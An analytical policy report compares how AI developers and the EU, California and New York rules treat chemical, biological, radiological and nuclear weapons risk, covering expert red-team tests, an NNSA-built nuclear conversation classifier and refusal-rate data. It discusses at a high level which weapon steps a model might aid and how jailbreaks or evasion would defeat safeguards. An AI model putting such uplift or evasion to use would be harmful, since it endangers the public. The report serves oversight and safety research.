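| G42, December 2025 | Biological threats | Biological | Unclear |
| Magic, December 2025 | Biological weapons assistance | Biological | Tests promised before deployment |

The name of a risk category does not reliably show which weapons a developer tests for. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both had a CBRN category in 2025, but the capability tests listed in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would have fitted a category for biology alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card has a smaller mismatch between its category, which is biological and chemical, and its section on safeguards, which is headed "Biological Safeguards".

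A developer may also test for more weapons than its framework names. Google DeepMind tested for all four in 2024 under a framework that named one. After adding the other three, it left chemistry out of its account of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge. Biology is the only field that appears consistently in developers' testing. Nearly every category in the table includes chemistry, but chemistry tests are the ones most often missing or hardest to identify.

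The label does affect what happens after a bad result. Since February 2025, a finding that a Google DeepMind model was dangerously good at designing nuclear weapons could count towards a threshold that requires safeguards before release, which was not possible under the 2024 framework.

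## Laws and codes that name all four, and OpenAI's second framework

Companies can choose which weapons their own safety frameworks cover, but the EU, California and New York have each adopted rules for advanced AI models that name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. All three came after Meta and OpenAI published their narrower categories. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to meet its legal duties and restored CBRN as a heading there.

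### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out procedures for complying with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets its obligations under the Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive proof. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones.

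CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories to the Code must always assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". A model can contribute to the CBRN risk by making it significantly easier for malicious people to get started, or by significantly increasing the harm they could do. The definition covers the design, acquisition and use of a weapon, so signatories must consider whether a model could help someone get the material for one. OpenAI in 2025, and Anthropic and Meta in 2026, gave the difficulty of getting nuclear material as a reason for having no nuclear threshold.

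The Code does not specify a number of deaths or amount of damage. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market and to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each risk themselves and may express the result in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

For CBRN, a signatory must write scenarios, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, work out how the harm could come about, and estimate how likely and how bad it would be. It must also define at least one measurable risk tier that the model hasn't reached. If tiers don't suit a systemic risk, a signatory may use a different kind of criterion, except for the four specified risks, which include CBRN. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must report its reasons to the AI Office, the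 Commission's body for overseeing such models.

This is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's approach in April 2025, when a risk had to be measurable before OpenAI would track it. The Code lists CBRN as a risk from the start, and developers have to find a way to measure it. The Code also addresses secrecy, which OpenAI had cited as a problem for nuclear weapons. Its examples of testing methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", presumably meaning unclassified tasks that stand in for secret ones. Developers don't have to run such tests, but their inclusion weakens the argument that a company can do little without access to classified information.

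However, the Code counts CBRN as one risk, not four. A signatory must write a tier for each risk, so it could argue that a tier about biological weapons is enough for the whole group. The Code's recitals give this argument some support, because they say scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which favours concentrating on biology. But under the recitals, signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose and to apply the precautionary principle where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. That would be hard to reconcile with ignoring a weapon because the tests are immature.

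### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, whose text appears in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as evading its developer's control or giving expert-level help in the "creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon".

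Information doesn't count if it is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). The baseline for uplift in Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly left out other companies' models. The rule here would probably exclude most of the nuclear answers that Google DeepMind's experts got from Gemini 3 Pro, since those were accurate but contained little that wasn't already on the web.

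California's legislators may not have had all four weapons in mind. The act's opening findings mention "biological attacks" but no other kind of weapon. The longer list may have come from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that report as finding growing evidence that models contribute to CBRN weapons risks for novices.

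SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

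A large developer that materially changes its SB 53 framework must also publish a justification within 30 days. Meta gave no reason for leaving radiological and nuclear weapons out of its 2025 framework. A large developer that removed them from its SB 53 framework now would have to justify the removal publicly if the change was material.

But the developer still chooses its own thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that SB 53 does not require developers to mitigate the risks they find. The objection is right in that the state sets no minimum standard, but a large developer breaks the law if it promises a safeguard in its framework and then doesn't apply it.

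New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same four weapons and the same figures as California. The duties are a little stricter than California's. The amending bill from the New York State Legislature requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and safeguards, while California requires only a description. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

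New York also has a better way to reconsider the list of weapons. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but that review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk. The New York office in charge of the RAISE Act will report annually from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the Act.

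The four-part list is also common in federal drafting. A proposed 2026 US Senate amendment, published by GovInfo, defines an AI security risk partly as the potential to help with any of the four types of weapon or an offensive cyber weapon.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) first published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is both OpenAI's official framework under the California law and its public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

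The new document lists CBRN as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code lists the same four risks, and OpenAI defined CBRN in almost the same words as the Code. Thirteen months after splitting the CBRN category, OpenAI had a framework that grouped all four types of weapon again.

The grouping doesn't extend to the tiers:

| CBRN tier | What the model can do | Weapons named |
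|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers little beyond public information, or gives experts minor help | None |
| 2 | Helps novices enough that they can create known threats | Biological and chemical |
| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help | Biological only |

Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and repeated its 2025 reasons for prioritizing biological tests and setting nuclear weapons aside. It gave no separate reason for setting radiological weapons aside, and promised to keep developing threat models for both nuclear and radiological weapons.

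METR had already sketched a framework with this structure in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the EU Code. The template always includes CBRN among the risks to assess, but its CBRN tier covers only models that help non-experts with chemical or biological weapons capable of causing more than 100 deaths. METR left out radiological weapons because it expected them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because it thought AI models couldn't overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. It warned that the template might not fully comply with the Code. The template also relies on biology to decide when a model has reached the tier, using the scores of models whose developers had already taken precautions.

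### What the lower figure means for each weapon

OpenAI now has two frameworks with very different ideas of how much harm matters.

| Document | People harmed | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed in one incident | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
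| METR's example framework | More than 100 killed | No figure |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's thresholds are at least 40 times the law's for deaths and 200 times for money. OpenAI acknowledged that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. It said the Preparedness Framework is meant to go beyond the law in some respects, but the law covers smaller-scale harms because its thresholds are lower.

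OpenAI's legal framework also leaves out serious injuries, which both states count. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the figure in SB 53 but not OpenAI's. The omission may not matter legally, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that its systemic risks include catastrophic risks as California defines them. It could matter in practice if staff plan their tests around the number of deaths, especially for chemical weapons, which can injure many more people than they kill.

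The lower figure makes the case for including chemical weapons much stronger. Chemical weapons alone might not have reached the Preparedness Framework's figure, but a chemical attack on a crowded place could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so they qualify under the state laws. Anthropic's argument that chemical attackers would need many attacks, and would probably be caught first, is much weaker here because a single attack is enough.

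Using biology tests to stand in for chemistry also becomes harder to defend. If both kinds of attack exceed the legal figure, a developer needs to know whether its model could help with either, even if a biological attack would be worse. The tiers also leave a gap, because tier 2 covers only help to novices, while the state laws cover expert-level help no matter who receives it. A model that gave a trained group substantial help with a known chemical weapon would meet neither tier 2 nor tier 3. It would seem to belong in tier 1, which includes models that lower barriers for experts.

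METR leaves out radiological weapons because a dirty bomb would kill few people. That is probably right, but under the state laws $1 billion in property damage is enough, even if nobody dies. Contaminating a business district might well cause that much damage, depending on whether a court counted the clean-up and the loss of use as property damage. (New York's law doesn't count a fall in the value of shares.)

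A developer could still reasonably conclude that the radiological risk from its model isn't material, because these weapons take little skill to make and publicly available information doesn't count. OpenAI didn't make that argument in either framework.

The lower figure makes no difference for nuclear weapons, because their harm would far exceed both figures. They count only if the risk is foreseeable and material, and it is fair to consider the shortage of fissile material when judging that.

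### Whether the rules restored the category

Lawmakers have arguably undone the split. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list in 2025, but a year later it told the public that it estimates the severity and probability of CBRN risks. It can't quietly drop that heading, because the EU Code and the state laws all name the four weapons, and a large developer that departs from its published framework can face penalties.

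OpenAI's framework suggests that the company met the wording of the rules without changing its priorities, and that the rules have so far mainly affected what it has to write about. It kept its existing weapons thresholds and didn't add a tier or a named test for radiological or nuclear weapons. The rules seem to allow this. California requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds, and "we are still researching this" does describe one, though in little detail. Tier 3 arguably meets the EU's requirement for a tier that the model hasn't reached, because OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below the matching Critical threshold.

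Anthropic also meets its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from that policy in February 2026, and the company's duties under the law stayed the same. The separation lets Anthropic concentrate its policy on the threats it considers most important, but someone who reads only that policy won't learn how the company handles the risks from radiological and nuclear weapons.

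No regulator appears to have said publicly whether a CBRN heading is enough if only two of the four weapon types have tiers. In the EU, the obvious place to settle this is the taskforce of the Code's signatories, chaired by the AI Office. The European Commission says the taskforce should help companies apply the Code coherently. California still has choices to make about how to carry out SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to influence AI policy well beyond the state.

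*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint about a different risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. This is an accusation and not a regulator's finding, but it shows why a similar complaint about nuclear or radiological weapons would be difficult to bring. The Midas Project could point to a specific commitment, but on those weapons OpenAI has committed only to more research and to talking with national security officials. A critic would therefore have to argue that the framework itself is inadequate. That argument may be easier to make in New York from January 2027, because developers there must describe their thresholds in detail.

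## Where nuclear and radiological testing went

OpenAI published results from testing its models for nuclear and radiological weapons risks before it split its CBRN category in April 2025. Since then, much of the work on nuclear weapons risks has involved the US government, which reveals little about it. Google DeepMind is the only large developer in this comparison that has since published expert assessments of radiological risk.

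### OpenAI's tests before the split

In December 2024, OpenAI published a system card for its reasoning model o1 that included a test on radiological and nuclear weapons. Nine experts questioned an unreleased version of the model that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. The next month, OpenAI (2025) described a similar exercise with ten experts in the system card for o3-mini, a smaller model.

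The data company Scale recruited the ten. They learned OpenAI's four CBRN risk levels and took a 20-question quiz on them. They then held 123 open-ended conversations with the model, looking for weapon-making steps it could help with, and rated the risk low in 61, medium in 54 and high in 8. Other experts reviewed the 8 and lowered all of them to medium or low. When OpenAI tried the same prompts on the finished model, every answer rated low, and most were refusals.

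A medium rating meant that the model gave experts meaningfully better help towards a known threat, so the specialists thought it had done this in 44% of the conversations. They were looking for such cases, so ordinary users would presumably find far fewer. No control group worked without the model, so the ratings are expert opinions and not measurements of uplift. Still, the model was clearly of some use to people in the field.

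OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering. The second has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge, practical know-how and calculation.

| Test | o3-mini (January 2025) | Deep research (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert conversations | 123 conversations, none rated high after review | Not reported |
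| 222 general questions | About the same as o1 | Slightly better than o1 |
| 87 expert questions | About 10% worse than o1 | 74%, the best of the models compared |

The second column comes from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, which covers a tool that browses the web and writes reports. The 74% is hard to interpret because OpenAI compared it only with other models' scores, whereas for several of its biology tests it also gave scores for human experts.

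In both cases OpenAI concluded that the product couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon. It said that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps, and that a full evaluation would require the US Department of Energy. For o3-mini, the conclusion applied only to the finished model, so it depended partly on the model's refusals remaining effective.

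By then OpenAI was already treating the four weapon types as two pairs. In the o3-mini system card, it scored chemical and biological threats as medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Radiological and nuclear threats had their own section and a written conclusion, but no score. OpenAI made this division official in April, citing secrecy and physical barriers rather than these results.

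### OpenAI and the national laboratories

OpenAI already had a way to take part in classified work when it made the change. According to *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer shared by researchers from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said the agreement would support their work on preventing nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that its own researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety.

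However, the agreement is mainly about scientists using the model rather than testing whether it is dangerous. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* has the same emphasis. In it, the acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, describes using AI to analyse data, design experiments and run facilities. OpenAI's example of joint safety testing was its earlier work with Los Alamos on whether advanced models could help create biological weapons. OpenAI expected the new agreement to lead to wider safety work on all four CBRN risks.

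OpenAI may have done that work, but it doesn't appear to have published any nuclear or radiological findings since it made the two weapons a Research Category, despite promising to share summaries where feasible. In its legal framework of May 2026, OpenAI was still promising threat models, which normally come before tests. It already had tests in early 2025, so the public record now contains less than it did before OpenAI classed the subject as research.

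### Government testing of Claude

Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA is the clearest public example of a government testing a commercial model for nuclear risk. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the testing began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. NNSA specialists tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot programme was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

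This arrangement addresses the problem of secrecy because NNSA staff know which details are dangerous and can recognise one in a model's answer without showing Anthropic the secret information they are comparing it with. A company can't study nuclear weapons fully outside a classified setting, as OpenAI said, but it can give its model to people who work inside one. Anthropic was doing this a year before OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off its tracked list.

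### How the nuclear classifier works

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the partnership had also produced a classifier, an automatic filter that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides built it:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.
2. From what they learned, they drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
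3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, ran them through the classifier, and sent the results to the NNSA.
5. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

The NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so artificial prompts solved a problem for both. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

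The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and didn't flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that the classifier passed 5.2% of the harmful conversations as harmless.

These figures also determine the share of harmful prompts in the test set. The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the average of 94.8% on harmful prompts and 100% on harmless ones, weighted by the number of each. If *h* is the harmful share, then 1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962, so *h* is about 0.73. A set of about 300 prompts would therefore have contained only about 80 harmless ones. No false alarms in 80 tries is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of making no errors on 80 of them.

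Small error rates matter because real users almost never try to build nuclear weapons. If one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were a genuine attempt, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each genuine case. Anthropic found false alarms once it started using the classifier on real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, identified them as harmless.

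The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts, though Anthropic didn't say how many prompts the testers sent or how many the classifier missed. At the time, Anthropic called the classifier experimental and ran it on only part of Claude's traffic.

A classifier is a safeguard and doesn't measure what a model can do. If it works, Anthropic can detect suspicious conversations without knowing whether Claude's answers would have helped, which makes it useful for a risk that the company no longer has a threshold for. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to maintaining the safeguards at its chemical and biological thresholds, but not to keeping this classifier running.

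### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn how developers and the government carried out some of this work, but very little about what they found.

| Work | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of early 2025 | Methods, expert ratings and some scores | The questions and conversations |
| OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories | Its purpose and the laboratories involved | Any results on nuclear or radiological risk |
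| NNSA testing of Claude | The start date and early models | What the testers found |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | How Anthropic built it and its scores on artificial prompts | The list of signs, the share of traffic covered and error rates in real use |
| Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro | Conclusions for each weapon and the outside testers' rating | The scenarios and the model's answers |

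Some of this secrecy is necessary. Publishing the list of signs would tell people how to avoid them, and describing a model's nuclear knowledge in detail could be dangerous. But the NNSA could probably say whether a model gives meaningful help beyond public sources without describing that help. Google DeepMind's outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro such a rating. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has none for nuclear or radiological risk.

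The US government has since begun setting up classified tests of frontier models on a larger scale, but for cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the June 2026 executive order behind them. Developers who take part are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a qualifying model to selected partners. The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

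The same objection and remedy apply to nuclear testing. A research centre with security clearance could check the NNSA's methods and publish a short verdict. That would be much better than the present arrangement, which requires the public to trust both the agency and the company.

### What nuclear experts recommend

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports on workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts there mostly supported the developers' argument about materials. They saw access to high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge, as the main obstacle, and thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. One suggestion was to focus on testing the security of nuclear sites instead of testing AI models.

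If material is the main obstacle, developers still need to know whether a model could help someone steal it. The experts named theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage of a nuclear facility as the two most severe outcomes. They thought a model might help attackers piece together public information about a site, plan an attack, or deceive staff.

This also lets developers avoid much of the secrecy. Testing whether a model can design a weapon requires classified knowledge, while the security of civilian sites is further from weapons design. Some information about site security is also secret, but the Forum hopes to develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information. In its 2025 explanation, OpenAI focused on building a weapon and didn't discuss this alternative.

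xAI names all four types of weapon in its risk category, but it wrote in August 2025 that it didn't evaluate Grok 4's radiological or nuclear capabilities. It judged its models' overall risk of enabling misuse to be low, citing strong existing controls on proliferation. Those controls are strong, but experts at the workshops pointed out that they depend partly on attackers not knowing how a particular site is protected. Nuclear operators have long published a lot about their work, which was safer when people had to request and read each document. A model that can collect and combine thousands of documents weakens that protection, so developers can't treat the controls as fixed.

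Other nonproliferation specialists want a larger say in these decisions. In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herzog and four colleagues called for a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They argued that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that it takes weapons experts to judge whether it poses a real danger.

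A forum like this could have examined the decisions by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to set nuclear weapons aside, and might well have agreed with them. The experts at the Vienna workshops gave good reasons to think developers should pay more attention to biology, since nuclear sites have physical barriers and mature security systems that biology lacks. But each company decided on its own and published at most a paragraph or a footnote about it.

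### Radiological weapons

Radiological weapons are the hardest of the four CBRN categories to classify, because the usual reasons for leaving out nuclear weapons don't apply well to them. Secrecy is the weakest of these reasons, since it limits what a developer can learn about radiological weapons but doesn't prevent testing. About half the topics in OpenAI's set of 87 expert questions concerned exposure to radiation or ways of obtaining and spreading radioactive material, and OpenAI wrote and used those questions without classified information. But it said it would need the Department of Energy's help to evaluate how radioactive material is secured.

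The argument about materials is better, but it is weaker for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones. The only physical barriers OpenAI mentioned in its deep research card were fissile material and the facilities for producing it. A dirty bomb needs neither, because it can use the strong radioactive sources found in hospitals and industrial firms, which are far more widespread than plutonium. OpenAI's question set covered both legal and illegal ways of getting such sources, which suggests that the company thought a model might help with that step.

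Getting hold of a radioactive source is also the step where a model's help would matter most. A dirty bomb takes little skill to make, so a test of design knowledge would probably find little uplift even from a very capable model. A useful test would measure whether the model helps people obtain a source, for instance by deceiving a supplier. Anthropic's nuclear classifier may not help much here. Anthropic says it screens for nuclear weapons development and allows discussion of nuclear medicine, and someone seeking a medical source could sound a lot like someone discussing nuclear medicine.

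OpenAI's definition of severe harm also includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so METR's point that these weapons would kill relatively few people isn't enough to rule them out. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima nuclear accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. A dirty bomb would have to do roughly that much damage to meet OpenAI's definition, which seems very unlikely because it would have a single source and leave a limited area to clean up. OpenAI can therefore reasonably leave dirty bombs out of its Preparedness Framework on grounds of severity, though it hasn't made that argument. The argument would fail under the much lower figure in the California and New York laws.

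Sabotage of a nuclear facility is different because the radioactive material is already there, so attackers don't need to obtain any. The Fukushima figure also shows that a large release can cause about as much economic damage as OpenAI's definition requires. Neither the shortage of materials nor the low expected damage is therefore a good reason to leave this threat out. But it doesn't fit easily into a category defined by weapons, and a company that thinks of radiological risk only as dirty bombs could miss it. OpenAI's 87 questions did cover sabotage of both power stations and other nuclear sites.

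Developers may already cover part of this threat elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum noted that the risks to nuclear sites resemble those to other critical infrastructure, and OpenAI and Meta both have thresholds for cyber attacks. Those thresholds could cover a model that can break into a power station's computers, although operators keep many critical control systems disconnected from outside networks. They wouldn't cover a model that helps plan a physical attack or recruit an insider. The Vienna workshops took place before OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so the experts' fairly reassuring view of the barriers around nuclear sites may already need revising.

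## Whether chemistry belongs with biology

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each gave at least a brief reason for setting nuclear weapons aside. None of them has published an argument for keeping chemical weapons with biological ones. Their documents contain enough to put one together, and it depends on four claims:

| Claim | Do developers make it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge holds back both kinds of weapon more than materials do | Yes. Anthropic used it to explain why it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons |
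| A model helps the same people in similar ways | Partly. The thresholds for known weapons describe one kind of attacker for both, and Meta expects ability in biology to carry over to chemistry |
| The same safeguards can cover both | Not directly. This is a reconstruction, and OpenAI's 2023 remark about "operational efficiencies" comes closest |
| Chemical attacks can do as much harm as the frameworks require | Partly. Anthropic calls past chemical attacks extremely damaging but gives no figures |

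### Knowledge and materials

Anthropic is very likely right that knowledge matters more for chemical and biological weapons than for radiological and nuclear ones, but that doesn't show that chemical and biological weapons resemble each other. Anthropic came closer to saying they do in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. There it described making a chemical weapon as a series of difficult steps that take knowledge and skill and often fail, and it described making a biological weapon in almost the same way.

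The best-known terrorist case partly supports this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, trained scientists and its own production plant. It bought what it needed through companies it controlled, yet the chemical weapon it released was of poor quality, and its attempts at biological weapons failed completely. The main obstacle in both fields was a lack of skill rather than materials, and more so in biology.

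Governments have since made the materials harder to get. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three lists according to how much legitimate use they have. Member states must declare the plants that handle them in large amounts and let inspectors in. About 40 countries also coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group. These controls have gaps. Inspectors look mainly for production on the scale a state would want, national rules on smaller purchases vary, and in July 2023 Congress let the main US programme for securing high-risk chemical sites expire.

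Biology has material controls too. Governments license work with the most dangerous pathogens, and many companies that make DNA to order screen the orders. But pathogens reproduce, so an attacker needs to get only a tiny amount past the controls, and only once. Because chemicals don't reproduce, an attacker needs more material to harm more people, and a supplier or customs officer is more likely to notice larger quantities.

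The claim about knowledge holds for a small chemical attack but weakens as the attack gets larger. Biological weapons have no such trade-off, or at most a much milder one.

Developers could measure how much a model helps someone overcome this obstacle. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on April 28, 2026 for the first of Meta's Muse models, includes 15 tasks on chemical weapons and 16 on biological ones, each representing a bottleneck that would normally stop an attacker. According to the report's overview, the chemical tasks cover acquisition, production and delivery, but in the detailed list all 15 concern making and preparing the substance. Two of the biological tasks concern acquisition. Meta's separate test of whether the model refuses chemical requests includes procurement and avoiding regulators, so Meta seems to think a model might help someone get around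 the controls, but it hasn't published a measurement of how much.

### Who gets help, and with what

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both describe a person with a basic technical background, whether the weapon is chemical or biological. Using the same description for both is reasonable, since a model that explains procedures and finds mistakes could greatly help either a chemistry graduate or a biology graduate.

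Some of the help is also the same for chemical and biological attacks. Meta wrote 13 further tasks on what it calls operational execution, such as planning an attack and keeping it secret. Muse Spark gave answers that Meta rated at least "possibly enabling" on 12 of them, as did the best of three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). But most of this help would be just as useful for a radiological attack or a bombing, so it doesn't set these two apart from other weapons.

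Chemistry and biology might differ in the laboratory work. A long debate in biosecurity concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that developers rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, which they use to question whether tacit knowledge matters as much in biology as people assume.

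The case is better evidence about chemistry than about biology, because chemical reactions don't have to be kept alive, and someone who succeeds at one kind of synthesis may still fail to grow a virus. It also supports arguments both for and against grouping the two. If a determined amateur can turn written instructions into a working product, then a model that writes better instructions is dangerous in chemistry. But the man did it in 2011, without a language model. The easier chemistry already is for such people, the less uplift a model gives them, and the thresholds measure uplift.

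Chemical and biological projects may also differ in how long an attacker needs to use a model. Anthropic assumes weeks or months for biology. If a chemical project takes less time, a jailbreak that works for an afternoon would be more dangerous, and safeguards that rely on catching people over a long series of conversations would have less chance to work.

### One set of safeguards

Some safeguards work for any subject. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps a thief from using it for chemistry as well as biology, and closing an account stops all of its owner's projects. These measures also cover cyber attacks and fraud, so they are no reason to pair chemistry with biology in particular. The case for pairing the two fields depends on whether subject-specific filters and refusals built for one also work for the other.

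Anthropic has separate safeguards for chemistry and biology, with different limits. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it monitors for chemical risks and maintains separate filters for "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content". Dual-use content has both peaceful and harmful uses, so the chemical filters block only material that is plainly about weapons. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also restricted access to dual-use biology research, but described no matching restriction for chemistry. It may have had a good reason, since ordinary industry uses so much chemistry that a broad filter would hinder many people.

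Meta's tests show how much refusal rates can differ between biology and chemistry. Meta measured how often several systems refuse harmful requests, using BioTIER for biology and its own set of requests about chemical weapons. It ran the tests in April and again in July, for its report on Muse Spark 1.1. The table gives the share of requests in English that each system refused. The April figures come from Meta's charts, which differ from its summary table by up to about two points.

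| Developer and models (April, July) | Biology, April | Chemistry, April | Biology, July | Chemistry, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1) | 98.0% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8) | 95.4% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5) | 74.7% | 88.4% | 69.2% | 97.0% |
| Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro in both) | 61.5% | 96.6% | 57.7% | 96.8% |

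The chemical requests are probably easier to recognise as harmful, because BioTIER includes research techniques with legitimate uses. A higher refusal rate in chemistry than in biology therefore doesn't mean that a system is safer in chemistry. Changes over time are more informative. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, refusals fell by 5.5 points in biology and rose by 8.6 in chemistry. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in both rounds, hardly changed in chemistry, which suggests that the test stayed about the same. OpenAI's biology figures alone would have wrongly suggested that its refusals of chemical requests were weakening too.

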